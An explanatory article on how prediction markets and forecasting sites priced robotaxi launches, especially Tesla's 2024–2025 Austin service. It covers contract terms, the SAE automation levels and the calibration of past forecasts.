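# Prediction markets on robotaxi launches, and how far they overestimated driverless cars

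## What a robotaxi contract asks and how to read its price

A prediction market is an exchange on which people trade contracts about future events. A robotaxi is a taxi with no human at the wheel. Forecasts and private bets about when robotaxis would arrive go back to the mid-2010s, and since 2024 traders have also bet real or play money on when particular companies would launch them. Most of that trading has concerned Tesla, the electric-car maker run by Elon Musk. Its best-known rival, Waymo, a sister company of Google, already had driverless taxis on the road when these markets opened. Because each price has a date, the trading has left an unusually exact record of what people expected from a new technology on a given date.

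### The contract and its price

Traders buy Yes or No shares on a question. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* describes the usual payoff, in which a Yes share may pay $1 if the event happens before the contract expires and nothing if it does not. A No share works the other way round. Almost every robotaxi contract is a deadline contract, such as "Will this company open a driverless taxi service by June 30?", and it comes with resolution criteria, the written rules that decide what counts as Yes.

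Traders set the odds, not a bookmaker. Kalshi, one of the two large real-money platforms, matches a buyer of Yes with a buyer of No, and together they put up the dollar that the winner will collect. If one pays 60 cents, the other pays 40, as Kalshi's *How are prices calculated?* explains. Polymarket, the other large platform, uses the same arithmetic.

Suppose a Yes share costs 59 cents, matching the 59% that one market on unsupervised Tesla driving once showed. The buyer risks 59 cents to gain 41. A trader who thinks the chance is 70% expects to get back 70 cents per share on average, so buying Yes offers an expected profit of 11 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is 50% expects a profit of 9 cents from buying No at 41 cents. Each purchase nudges the price towards the buyer's estimate. Only someone who thinks the chance is 59% expects no profit from either side, which is why a price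 of 59 cents can be read as a 59% chance.

The *Prediction Market FAQ* on the blog Astral Codex Ten argues that market prices should be taken seriously because traders want to make money. If a market were consistently worse than the best expert, anyone could get rich by betting on what that expert believed, and those bets would move the price toward the expert's estimate. This is a good argument when a market has plenty of money in it and similar questions come up often. It is weaker for a one-off question about one company's launch date, since nobody has a long record of being right about it.

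Even in a healthy market, the price is only a rough guide to the probability. The displayed figure may not be a price at which anyone can trade, because Polymarket shows the midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell. Offers of 34 and 40 cents appear as 37%. Prices can also be off because trading ties up money. If Yes trades at 3 cents in January, a trader who is certain that no service will open this year has to lock away 97 cents until December to earn 3. That is a return of about 3%, which a savings account might beat, so the price can stay at 3 cents. A reply to the forum post *Don't interpret prediction market prices as probabilities* ranks tying up money as by far the biggest distortion. The reply's writer adds that, because traders can sell before a market closes, they often think less about the result than about what probability other people will give it.

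*Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) analysed more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found that prices were informative, and became more so as closing time approached, but showed a clear favourite–longshot bias. Cheap contracts paid out less often than their prices implied, and expensive ones more often. Such distortions matter most for prices near 0% and 100%, so a robotaxi contract at 4% may mean little more than "no".

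### Four places to look for a forecast

Polymarket and Kalshi both take real money. Kalshi started in 2021 as the first federally licensed prediction market in the United States. Polymarket began as a cryptocurrency platform outside that system and, according to Everything-PR's *Polymarket vs Kalshi* (2026), entered it in 2025 by buying a licensed exchange.

For a robotaxi contract, the more important difference is who decides the result. According to Polymarket's documentation, someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond behind it, other users have a period to challenge it, and disputed cases go to UMA, a separate blockchain system. Kalshi settles its own contracts. Under one of its rule filings, it can work out a fair split between the two sides if missing data make the outcome impossible to determine.

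Manifold uses play money called mana. New users get 1,000 mana free and can never turn it into cash. Anyone can write a question, and whoever writes it settles it by their own judgment, although moderators can overturn a bad call. They can also cancel a market, which the site shows as N/A. Traders then get their stakes back and lose any profit they had made by selling early, according to Manifold's FAQ. Although mana is worth nothing outside the site, Manifold says traders have a reason to be careful because they compete for standing, and it publishes its own accuracy record in support.

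Metaculus has no trading and says it is not a prediction market. It asks users for a probability or a spread of dates and publishes the median of their answers, weighting recent ones more heavily. Forecasters earn scores and sometimes prize money. Administrators settle every question, and can declare one Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened or Annulled when events have overturned an assumption behind it. Metaculus forecasts aren't distorted by locked-up cash, but a wealthy forecaster who disagrees with everyone else can't profit by betting heavily.

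### Who is driving

Many contracts take their terms from the engineering society SAE International. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving features into six levels by how the human and the machine divide the driving.

- Level 0: the human does all the driving. A car with automatic emergency braking still counts as level 0, because the brakes step in only for a moment.
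- Level 1: the system handles either steering or speed. Adaptive cruise control holds the gap to the car in front while the driver steers.
- Level 2: the system handles both, and the driver watches the road and corrects mistakes. AGI Friday's *We Regret To Inform You There Will Be No Tesla Robotaxis*, a newsletter post from spring 2025, put a Tesla owner commuting on the company's "supervised full self-driving" software here.
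- Level 3: the car does all the driving in certain conditions, but a human must take over when it asks. At the time of the same post, a Mercedes driver could read a book in a traffic jam on some Californian and Nevadan highways, in daylight and below 40 mph.
- Level 4: the car needs no human fallback inside its set limits, such as one city. A Waymo passenger can fall asleep in the back, and if something breaks the car brings itself to a safe stop.
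- Level 5: the same, wherever and whenever a competent human could drive. SAE imagines an owner sending the car to an airport to fetch the family.

SAE says that no test can establish a feature's level, though contract writers like these levels because they look objective. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what the feature is meant to do in production, so a prototype with a level 4 design counts as level 4 even while a test driver sits ready to take over. A contract on "Will this company have a level 4 car on the road by June?" could therefore pay Yes for a car that nobody yet trusts to drive alone. Limits on where the vehicle can operate also matter, since airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at level 4 for decades. SAE refuses to use the term "self-driving" because people apply it both to cars with no driver present and to cars in which the software does only part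 of the driving.

The most important distinction for the Tesla contracts is between supervised and unsupervised driving. In supervised driving, the software drives while a human must watch and be ready to intervene. In unsupervised driving, no human has to watch continuously, either in the car or on a screen elsewhere. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE terms, has a test for anyone in a car: you're still driving if you're expected to pay attention.

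A car with an empty driver's seat may still be supervised. A safety driver is an employee who sits in that seat and can take the controls, while a safety monitor is one who sits elsewhere, usually in the front passenger seat, and can stop the car. If the monitor's job is to watch the road for the whole trip, the driving is supervised, although the car looks driverless in photographs. The closest case in the SAE standard is a person in the back seat who holds down a button on the key fob while the car parks itself, and lets go if a dog runs out. SAE calls that person a remote driver, even though they are inside the car.

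Help from outside the car also comes in two kinds. With remote advice (SAE's term is remote assistance), the car stops at an obstacle it cannot identify and requests help. A worker looks through its cameras, sees that the obstacle is an empty bag, and tells the car to go ahead. The car still does all the driving, and level 4 permits this kind of help. With remote driving, a person somewhere else steers or brakes in real time, and SAE does not count that as automation. In an intermediate case, a worker watches one car's video feed for the whole trip, ready to press a stop button. Under the definition used here, that is supervised driving, although a passer-by could not tell that anyone was supervising.

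### Four events that all sound like "launch"

Headlines about a robotaxi launch conflate at least four events, and a contract may depend on any one of them. The first is a demonstration of capability, in which a car makes a trip with nobody supervising. The second is an announcement, which takes only a press release. The third is the opening of a service to the public, and the fourth is a regulator granting a permit. Holding a permit doesn't mean a company is running cars, and some companies may run cars without one where the law doesn't require it. SAE's levels don't show whether a company has a permit, because the standard describes them as technical rather than legal.

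At noon on June 30, the chief executive of Larkspur, an invented company, declares its robotaxi service open. Twelve cars carry paying riders, all invited by the company, around the city centre. In each car, an employee in the front passenger seat watches the road with a hand near a stop button. That afternoon, a thirteenth car drives itself from the factory to a customer's house, with nobody inside or watching remotely. The state requires a permit for commercial driverless service, and Larkspur's application is still pending. Four contracts expire at midnight.

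| Will Larkspur, by June 30, ... | Result | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| complete a trip on public roads with no human supervising? | Yes | the factory delivery |
| announce a robotaxi service? | Yes | the noon declaration |
| open a driverless taxi service to the general public? | No | riders need an invitation, and an employee supervises each car |
| receive a state permit for driverless commercial service? | No | the application is pending |

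A trader who knew all these facts in advance would have paid up to a dollar for each of the first two contracts and nothing for the others. Two contracts on "the Larkspur launch" could therefore trade at 95% and 5%, and both prices could be sound even if traders agreed about the cars.

A fifth contract, reading only "Will Larkspur launch a level 4 robotaxi by June 30?", would be ambiguous. The company could say that its design is level 4 and that it has launched, while a sceptic could point to the employee with the stop button. On Manifold, the answer would depend on whoever wrote the question, and on Polymarket it could be decided through a dispute. Experienced contract writers try to remove such ambiguities beforehand. Hetzner reported in *Tesla's robotaxi service launched last week* (2025) that the Polymarket contract on a Tesla launch in June 2025 excluded services limited to employees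 or invited testers, cars delivering themselves from the factory, and software for private owners. Strict terms like these make a Yes harder to reach, so a trader who has read only the title will overpay for it.

### What it would take to show that prices ran early

Testing whether traders systematically expected driverless service too early requires looking at many forecasts together. The usual test is calibration, which measures how closely stated probabilities match the share of events that happen. If traders are well calibrated, about 60% of the contracts they price at 60 cents will pay Yes. If only 30% do, the prices were too high. Good calibration does not require knowing the future. Metaculus gives the example of a coin flip, where anyone can get the odds right without being able to predict the result.

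One missed deadline is weak evidence that traders were too optimistic, because a price of 59% implies a 41% chance of No. If the contracts were independent, perfectly calibrated traders would see three misses in a row at that price about 7% of the time, which would suggest overoptimism. They would see ten in a row about once in 7,500 tries, which would be strong evidence of it.

The outcomes of robotaxi contracts usually aren't independent of one another. When markets on June, July and August launches by the same company all resolve No because the same software wasn't ready, the three failures amount to little more than one piece of evidence. A long list of expired Tesla contracts may therefore reflect only a handful of separate facts about one company and its chief executive. Contracts on several companies over several years provide more evidence.

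The result also depends on which day's price is used. A contract might trade at 59% in January and at 2% on its last afternoon, when it is clear that no robotaxis have launched. Closing prices make almost any market look more accurate than it was, so a fair comparison uses prices from a time chosen in advance, such as three months before each deadline. The same applies to the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome.

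A contract's wording can also make traders look more optimistic about driverless cars than they were. Suppose two traders bought Yes on the third contract and lost their stakes. One correctly predicted that Larkspur would run twelve cars for invited riders, but missed the line about the general public. The other expected a thousand cars open to everyone. A calibration chart would count both losses as too much optimism, though the first trader only misread the rules.

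## 2015 to 2024: company promises, forecasting questions and personal wagers

Most evidence of what people expected from driverless cars before 2024 comes from company announcements, unpaid forecasts on public websites and a few bets between individuals. These are harder to interpret than a market price. An executive who says "next year", for example, gives no probability and loses no money if the prediction is wrong. Still, they show how often the expected date had already slipped by the time traders could bet on a Tesla launch.

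### Musk's moving date

In autumn 2014, Elon Musk thought the technology for a fully autonomous car was five or six years away. By December 2015 he had cut that estimate to about two years, as Korosec (2015) reported in *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years* after an interview. By autonomy he meant a car less likely than a person to have an accident, and he expected regulators to need at least another year, and in some places five or more. His forecast proved much less accurate than his warning that a demonstration is easy, while software that works on millions of roads in snow and dust is hard.

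Most of the series below comes from two lists of Musk's statements, one in Dennin's *Tesla Autonomy Day* and the other in *Tesla's Robotaxi Revolution!* (2025) on DSHR's Blog. The January 2016 entry is a tweet preserved in AGI Friday.

| Date | Musk's forecast | State of things at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | Full self-driving within three years | Drivers still had to watch the road |
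| December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Drivers still had to watch the road |
| January 2016 | In about two years, an owner in Los Angeles can summon a car from New York | No Tesla could make the trip alone |
| October 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York without a touch of the controls, by the end of 2017 | No such drive |
| February 2018 | The same drive in three months, or six at the outside | No such drive |
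| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | No robotaxis |
| January 2022 | Self-driving software safer than a human that year | Tesla had opened its test software to all North American buyers, who still had to supervise it |

Musk's April 2019 forecast matters most here because it was about taxis. He told an investor event that the software would have all its features by the end of 2019, that Tesla would be confident by the second quarter of 2020 that nobody in the car needed to look out of the window, and that regulators in at least some places would agree by the end of 2020. He said the million robotaxis would also appear in 2020, "for sure". Fortune (2025) described this as "a future that never came".

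Tesla got stuck on the step before regulatory approval, though Musk had often described regulators as the uncertain part. In spring 2025 the software in customers' cars was still at level 2, which requires a human to supervise, so permission to remove the human would have been of little use.

A million robotaxis was at least conceivable because the cars were supposed to exist already. Musk had announced in October 2016 that every new Tesla would carry enough cameras for full self-driving, and owners expected to be able to send their cars out as taxis. The fleet could have appeared almost overnight if the software had worked, but because every car depended on that software, a single unsolved problem kept the number at zero.

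Investors sued Tesla over statements like these. In September 2024 a federal judge dismissed the case, accepting Tesla's argument that the statements were corporate puffery, meaning optimism too vague to rely on.

### Promises from other companies

Musk was the most persistent forecaster in the industry, but many others made predictions too. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and has founded robot companies, keeps a table of twenty predictions by major executives, which he presents as a snapshot of the mood in 2017. Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that eighteen of them had fallen due by the start of 2026 and none had come true, even late. Brooks chose the table and grades it strictly, since he does not count a service as driverless if remote workers help the cars. A more lenient judge might count one or two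 as correct, but that would still be a very bad record for people who knew their own engineering schedules.

Motional, owned by the carmaker Hyundai and the parts supplier Aptiv, is a typical case. It was already running robotaxis with human backup in Las Vegas when its chief executive, Karl Iagnemma, told Fortune (2021) that they would be fully driverless by 2023. In February 2026 the company's new chief executive promised driverless commercial service "later this year" (Major, 2026, *Our Journey to Commercialize Driverless Ride Hail in Las Vegas*).

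Google did better. Korosec reported in 2015 that Google hoped to commercialise its driverless technology by 2020, and in October 2020 its sister company Waymo opened rides without safety drivers to the public around Phoenix. Waymo later promised to add Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and added both. Its promises were narrower than Tesla's, usually limited to a named city, which is probably a large part of why it could keep them.

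### Forecasters with nothing to sell

Forecasting site users don't have the obvious incentive that executives have to name early dates, so their answers are a better guide to whether people misjudged the technology itself.

Ten days after Musk's December 2015 interview appeared, the Metaculus user zavaindar (2015) asked the site's forecasters about roughly the same timetable in *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?*. The forecast, which drew on 198 people, stood at 35% when the question closed in March 2016, and administrators resolved it as No in January 2018. That outcome doesn't make 35% a bad forecast, but the figure does show that a crowd with nothing to gain thought Musk had about a one in three chance of meeting a timetable that he missed by years.

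Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site, has a fuller record. Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde's *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge* (2018) reports on a tournament held there from July 2017 to August 2018, with nearly 1,600 forecasters. Eight of the tournament's questions were about driverless cars. On six of them, the crowd leaned optimistic for the first half of the time the question was open, and on five of those six it later shifted towards pessimism.

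One question was whether General Motors, which had announced plans to test autonomous cars in New York City, would do so before April 2018. Even a test with a backup driver would have counted. Forecasters kept the chance at 70% until the end of 2017. They halved it in early January, reasoning that the company was busy with its tests in California, and gave up on the test after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March. General Motors did not run the test in time. A 70% forecast for an event that doesn't happen has a Brier score of 0.49, about twice as bad as the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

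The crowd was also too hopeful about safety. In mid-January 2018 it was 90% sure that California would receive fewer than ten reports of crashes involving autonomous vehicles in the first half of the year. The state received 26. Some of the excess may reflect more test cars on the road, though forecasters had also expected few test cars.

The same crowd ended up too pessimistic about Waymo. The question was whether the company would launch "a driverless transportation service open to the public" before July 2018. The forecast started at about 75% in November 2017, fell to 15% in the new year, and stayed there for more than a month until the organisers settled the question as Yes on March 13. Kapoor and colleagues report that the crowd was split, with nearly everyone more than 80% confident in either Yes or No. Those who said No cited legal liability and public distrust.

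Forecasters may have understood the cars better than the question's terms. Under its background notes, a service for members of Waymo's Early Rider Program, a selected group, counted as public, and an employee could be in the car if they were not in the driver's seat. Waymo's trial in Arizona met those terms. It could well have failed under Polymarket's 2025 rules for Tesla, which excluded services limited to invited testers. The Yes resolution is therefore weak evidence that forecasters had underrated driverless cars.

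Forecasters with no product to sell were also too early at first, but they changed their minds faster than the executives did. In *Will a Tesla car demonstrate fully autonomous capability*, tdevassal (2021) asked Metaculus about the end of 2021, and the forecast was 1% when the question closed that October. Forecasters also finished at 1% on Metaculus' *On January 1, 2024, will an ordinary person be able to take* (2022), about a self-driving taxi from Oakland to San Francisco in rush hour. Both questions resolved No. The forecasters deserve only modest credit, because these are closing figures.

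In *Longbets series*, Barnett (2020) asked whether driverless cars would be commercially available in Las Vegas by May 27, 2024. The final forecast was 1%, and the question settled No. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, opened a service in the city less than sixteen months after the deadline. By then Metaculus had asked the question again in *Long bet rerun* (2024), with a deadline in May 2029. The new forecast was 80% in January 2025 and still only 85% after Zoox opened. Zoox's rides were free at first, so forecasters may have doubted whether they counted as commercial.

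### Private bets

Bets between named people usually have clearer terms than forecasts, and both sides know that the loser will have to pay publicly. In November 2010, before Tesla's promises, the writer Timothy B. Lee made a $500 bet with the journalist Ryan Avent about self-driving cars, to be settled when Avent's infant daughter turned 16 in 2026. *A Bet* (Lee, 2010) sets out the terms. Avent would win if, on that birthday, someone without a driver's licence could legally get into a commercially available self-driving car in Washington, nap, and wake up in Philadelphia. Lee did not expect this to be possible before the 2030s. The legal condition favours Lee, because Washington had not yet authorised driverless deployment when the think tank IFP submitted its *Testimony on Washington DCs Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act*.

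The best-known wager is between two programmers, John Carmack, co-creator of the video game Doom, and Jeff Atwood, co-founder of the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. In 2022 they bet $10,000, payable to a charity of the winner's choice. Carmack wins if level 5 cars are commercially available to passengers in major cities by January 1, 2030. In *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, Atwood defines a major city as any of the ten most populous in the United States. He defines level 5 as a car that does all the driving in all conditions except natural disasters and emergencies, so the passenger only has to pick a destination.

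The bet requires level 5, so Waymo could cover all ten cities with level 4 cars and Carmack would still lose. Brooks noted in January 2026 that no company was even claiming level 5. Coding Horror's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* (2025), posted on Atwood's own forum, includes a research summary written by ChatGPT in June 2025, which concluded that Atwood was more likely to win.

Metaculus forecasters were less sure. Metaculus' *When will these degrees of self-driving car autonomy be developed* (2020) opened in March 2020 and covers the dates at which levels 3, 4 and 5 become commercially available. Administrators dated level 4 to October 2020 and level 3 to April 2021, so the more demanding level came first. In November 2025, the median forecast for level 5 was August 2029, five months before Carmack's deadline, which would make him a slight favourite if taken literally. That date seems far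 too early for a capability nobody claims to have, and the forecasters may have used a looser definition of level 5 than Atwood does. The bet has just over three years to run.

Another open question, in Metaculus' *Long Bets series*, is whether by January 1, 2037, Tesla will have become the first company with a million cars capable of level 4 on over 90% of public roads in the contiguous United States. The question comes from Long Bets, a site where people register long-term public wagers. The forecast fell from 74% in June 2026 to 56% in August, but only 45 people had answered, so a few of them changing their minds could account for the drop. The answer would be No even if Tesla reached a million such cars by the deadline, if another company had done so first.

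### Brooks's scorecard and the sceptics' misses

Brooks published dated predictions on January 1, 2018, because he saw an immense amount of hype (Brooks, 2022, *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*). He has graded himself every January since and intends to continue until 2050. In 2026 he judged that the predictions had held up well and that he had been slightly too optimistic overall.

Most of Brooks's predictions take the form "no earlier than" a given year, so they fail only if something happens early. A prediction that a lane reserved for driverless cars will open no earlier than 2021, for example, stands even if no such lane ever opens. His record is therefore good evidence that the 2017 promises were unrealistic, but weaker evidence that he knew when things would happen.

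The informative entries are therefore the ones about things that have since happened. Brooks predicted that driverless taxi services would operate in ten major US cities no earlier than 2025. Axios' *Future of Mobility* reported Waymo operating in ten cities in early 2026, so he was very close on the number of cities, although he had also expected the cars to be used with drivers at other times. He predicted services in fifty of the hundred largest cities no earlier than 2028, which still looks likely to hold.

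Brooks did much worse on driverless taxis that pick up and drop off passengers wherever they like, even within a limited area, which he predicted would arrive no earlier than 2032. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He declined to count it as a miss because Waymo's cars stop in fewer places than human drivers would, and because they rely on remote staff when they get stuck. The first objection is fair, but the second conflicts with the SAE standard, which permits remote advice at level 4. By the standard's definition, Brooks was too pessimistic by most of a decade.

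Other sceptics made a similar mistake by treating a setback or a missed date as proof of something larger. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* described sceptics as "ultimately validated" after authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. The order applied to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, which shut down within the year. Waymo kept operating, and by spring 2025 it was giving 200,000 rides a week with no safety driver, according to figures quoted on DSHR's Blog.

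Two of the wrong predictions were about Tesla itself. Daniel Reeves, who writes AGI Friday, had been optimistic about driverless cars in 2011 but offered to eat his hat if Musk's 2016 summoning forecast came anywhere near true, which it did not. In 2025 he predicted that Tesla would reach real level 4 only after adopting lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers, along with the radar and detailed maps that Musk had mocked Waymo for using. The Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, relies on cameras and has neither lidar nor radar. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that Tesla was years from any realistic deployment of a taxi with no steering wheel, and that it might never happen. The Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, began carrying paying members of the public in Austin that September.

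### The first Tesla contracts

In April 2024 Musk announced that Tesla would unveil its robotaxi on August 8, and both large platforms, Kalshi and Polymarket, opened contracts on whether it would meet that date. Kalshi's *Tesla Robotaxi revealed on time?* (2024) paid Yes if Tesla showed a physical mock-up, not just a drawing, before August 9. Polymarket's contract, which Accrue's *Tesla Robotaxi unveiling delayed?* reproduces, paid Yes if the unveiling slipped past August 8, and could settle as soon as Tesla announced a delay. Traders who expected Tesla to meet the date would therefore buy Yes on Kalshi and No on Polymarket.

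Kalshi warned traders on its page that Musk was known for overoptimistic timelines, and quoted his biographer Walter Isaacson saying that Musk is "always wrong by two or three times". Fortune (2024) reported on July 11 that Tesla had postponed the event until October so that its teams could build more prototypes. Four days later, Musk wrote that he had asked for a change to the front of the car, according to ABC News' *Tesla CEO Elon Musk appears to confirm delay in Aug. 8 robotaxi*. Tesla showed the Cybercab in October, about six months after the announcement instead of four, which was a smaller miss than Isaacson described.

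Kalshi's contract settled No. Struct, a site that mirrors Polymarket's data, lists late trades in the Polymarket contract at 97 to 99.9 cents for Yes, prices that make sense only once a delay is almost certain. Those trades don't show what traders believed in April, so the episode is not evidence that traders believed Musk's date. Both markets were also very small. Polymarket's contract drew 103 traders and about $66,000, and Kalshi's drew about $61,000. By comparison, Tesla's shares gained more than $257 billion in value over the eleven trading days before news of the delay, partly because of excitement about the same event.

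Neither contract depended on whether the car could drive itself. After October 2024, when Musk promised unsupervised driving in Texas and California during 2025, traders could bet on the robotaxi service. In June 2025, according to Futurism, Musk pointed his followers to one of those contracts as a "money-making opportunity".

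## 2025: the Austin launch and the contracts that settled differently

The contract that Musk recommended was Polymarket's "Will Tesla launch a driverless Robotaxi service before July?". It opened around the beginning of June 2025, weeks before the planned launch in Austin, Texas. Musk had first announced the June date in January. On an earnings call in April, Fortune reported, he told investors that Tesla would sell rides in fully autonomous Model Y cars, starting with 10 to 20 of them. In the second week of June, a nine-second clip of a driverless Model Y on an Austin street spread online, and Fortune (2025) reported that Musk had tentatively set the launch for June 22.

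### The June contract

Yes shares cost 14 cents when Musk called the contract a money-making opportunity, about two weeks after it opened. At that price, a buyer would get back about seven times the stake if Tesla met the deadline. Electrek's *Elon Musk said to bet on Tesla delivering Robotaxi in June* reported that traders had wagered less than $500,000 before his comment. By June 30, the total had passed $7 million. Hetzner reported that one account bought 420,000 Yes shares at an average of about 12 cents. Those shares cost about $50,000 in total and would pay $420,000 if Tesla met the deadline.

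Tesla opened the service on June 22 at a flat fare of $4.20, as Condon (2025) reported in *Elon Musk launches Tesla robotaxi service in Austin with $4.20 flat fee*. Nearly a dozen cars ran between 6 a.m. and midnight, and each carried a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. Riders needed an invitation. Most went to Tesla's prominent online supporters, according to S&P Global's *Tesla's new robo-taxi service in Austin invites early customers* (2025). The launch date matched the one Musk had given, and the number of cars was roughly what he had said it would be.

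The price of Yes fell anyway. On June 23 the financial analyst Gordon Johnson remarked that stock investors were celebrating a robotaxi launch while bettors had just lowered the odds of one. Both reactions made sense because the contract excluded services limited to invited testers. Tesla had eight days to open the service to everyone and gave no sign that it would. On June 27 a Tesla drove itself from the factory to its new owner, about half an hour away, but the rules also excluded factory deliveries. Hetzner found Yes at 2% on the morning of June 30, Electrek put it below 1%, and the contract settled No.

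The market's 14% forecast was not a gross overestimate, even though the event didn't happen. Traders thought No was about six times as likely as Yes, and the forecast's Brier score was only 0.02. The event was also plausible, since Tesla opened the service to the public nine weeks after the deadline, with employees still in the cars. Anyone who bought Yes on Musk's advice made a bad bet, but the market as a whole was never as confident as he was.

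The market's large volume includes late trades that added almost nothing to its forecast. Accrue's *Will Tesla launch a driverless Robotaxi service before July?* gives a lifetime volume of $11.9 million and Struct gives $18 million, so the two sites evidently count differently. On either count, millions of dollars changed hands after Hetzner's report on the last morning, when hardly any doubt remained. In one of the final trades, a buyer put up almost $120,000 for No shares that would earn about $120, and the account on the other side paid $120 for a tiny chance of collecting almost $120,000.

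Some of the losing traders then bet on the next deadline. Electrek found one who had lost $28,000 on the June contract and put another $27,000 on a launch by the end of July, when the market price implied a 21% chance.

### Unsupervised driving by the end of the year

On that same June 30, a week after the Austin cars turned out to have an employee in the passenger seat, traders still gave Tesla a 59% chance of releasing unsupervised Full Self-Driving by December 31. Polymarket had opened this contract in May. Molla's *After Tesla earnings, prediction markets think unsupervised FSD is less likely* describes the odds as pretty high until the discovery in late June.

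Traders seem to have expected that once Tesla could open a taxi service, it would soon be able to remove the employee. If the 21% chance of a public launch in July had applied to every month through December, the chance of a launch in at least one of the six months would have been 1 − 0.79⁶, or about 76%. The stricter contract, which also required that nobody supervise, traded only 17 points lower. This comparison is rough, because the monthly chance would not really have stayed constant and the stricter contract could also resolve Yes through software for private owners.

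Events in Austin gave reasons to doubt that the service could run without its safety monitors. In July, on the day Musk enlarged the service area, a near accident involving an oncoming train raised the question of what would have happened with nobody aboard to intervene. Elias Martinez, host of the FSD Community Tracker, which gathers data from Tesla owners, argued that the service hadn't grown because it was nowhere near safe enough to do without the monitors (Fortune, 2025).

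The price fell to its lowest point since May after Tesla's autumn earnings call, where Musk said the company now had "clarity" on achieving unsupervised driving. With ten weeks left, traders had evidently hoped for more. Molla adds that former leaders of Tesla's self-driving work no longer expected a release that year either. Tesla began testing cars with no employee aboard in December, but this was not a public release. The last trades that Struct lists, from about the turn of the year, priced No at 99.8 to 99.9 cents, and the contract settled No.

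Unlike in the June case, traders had favoured the outcome that did not happen. They were also wrong about the hard part, removing the supervisor. A later section covers why they priced that outcome at 59%.

### The September opening

On September 3, Tesla announced that its Robotaxi app was open to the public. The OECD runs a monitor that gathers press reports about AI and summarises them by machine. Its entry *Tesla Opens Robotaxi App to Public Amid Safety and Regulatory Concerns* includes a Korean report that people who downloaded the app still faced a wait. But riders no longer had to be on Tesla's hand-picked invitation list, which had kept the June contract from settling as Yes.

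Polymarket had listed the same question with a series of later deadlines. Only the date in the rules differed, so comparing the contracts shows what the opening changed.

| Deadline for a driverless service | Last trades | Likely settlement |
|---|---|---|
| June 30, 2025 | No at 99.9¢ | No |
| July 31, 2025 | No at 99.9¢ | No |
| August 31, 2025 | No above 99¢ | No |
| October 31, 2025 | Yes at 99.9¢, about September | Yes |
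| December 31, 2025 | Yes at 99.9¢, about September | Yes |
| June 30, 2026 | Yes at 99.9¢, about September | Yes |

The trades come from Struct, which does not list settlements, so the three Yes results are inferences, though strong ones. Trading stopped about three months before the deadline in the December contract and about nine months before it in the June 2026 contract, as it would if Polymarket had settled both early. In the October contract, one trader paid about $89,000 for Yes shares that could earn a profit of only $89, which few people would do unless the result looked certain.

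The August contract on Struct expired three days before the app opened. A trader who bought Yes for August lost the whole stake, while one who bought Yes for October on the same belief about Tesla was paid in full. The July contract expired about five weeks before the app opened, so its 21% odds on June 30 look reasonable too. Under this wording, traders had given low odds to the summer deadlines that Tesla missed, so they were not wildly early.

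A trader on Manifold's *Will Tesla have driverless ride-hailing in the US by end of year?* quoted an Electrek report that Tesla had moved safety monitors into the driver's seat in the week of the opening. Electrek argued that this put the cars back at level 2. The report fits poorly with the Yes results, because the Polymarket rules gave a safety driver in the driver's seat as their example of what did not count.

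The move seems to have applied only to some trips. Traders on Manifold's *Will we conclude Tesla launched level 4 robotaxis in summer 2025?* (2025) describe employees taking the driver's seat for highway routes and in bad weather. Daniel Reeves, who runs that market, wrote in spring 2026 that the driver's seats in Austin had been empty for ten months, with or without a monitor beside them. Polymarket's rules required a service on which a member of the public could take a qualifying ride, but did not require every ride to qualify, so ordinary city trips were probably enough.

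The timing also shows that the opening had little to do with better software. On June 30 a Tesla enthusiast asked Musk when one supervisor could oversee three cars. Musk replied that it would happen as soon as Tesla felt it was safe, "probably within a month or two". Two months later the service was open to more people, and on some routes the supervisor had moved closer to the controls.

### The same cars under two sets of rules

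Two Polymarket contracts about the same company and city, both with a deadline of December 31, 2025, settled in opposite ways because a few clauses in their terms differed.

| Point | "Driverless" contract | "Unsupervised" contract | Tesla in autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee in the passenger seat | Allowed for emergencies, if not placed to take control | Ruled out if they must watch continuously or stay ready to intervene | Present on city rides |
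| Employee in the driver's seat | Ruled out | Ruled out if the service requires one | Present on some rides, such as highway trips |
| Remote staff | Allowed for emergencies, but not to drive | Allowed for emergencies, but not to supervise continuously | Role not disclosed |
| Access | General public, not just invited testers | Broadly accessible | App open to the public |
| Software for owners' own cars | Does not count | Counts | Owners still had to supervise |
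| Name | No condition | Must indicate that no human needs to intervene | Owners' software still sold as "supervised" |
| Settlement | Yes | No | |

The passenger-seat clause largely explains why the contracts settled differently. The "driverless" contract allowed an employee to supervise the whole trip, as long as they weren't in the driver's seat. Its rules were therefore looser than its title suggested, whereas traders are usually caught out by rules that are stricter than the title. Someone who bought No in August because every Tesla taxi still had a supervisor would have lost money despite being right about the supervisors.

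Electrek and Hetzner read the clause differently. In June, Electrek argued that the launch would not count because an employee kept a finger on a kill switch and riders needed invitations. Hetzner thought that opening the service to all Austin residents would be enough to turn the contract to Yes. In September, the service stopped requiring invitations but kept the employees, and Yes rose to 99.9 cents, which supports Hetzner's reading. Electrek's objection was still reasonable, because a person who can stop a car has some control over it, and the rules did not specify how much control would disqualify the launch.

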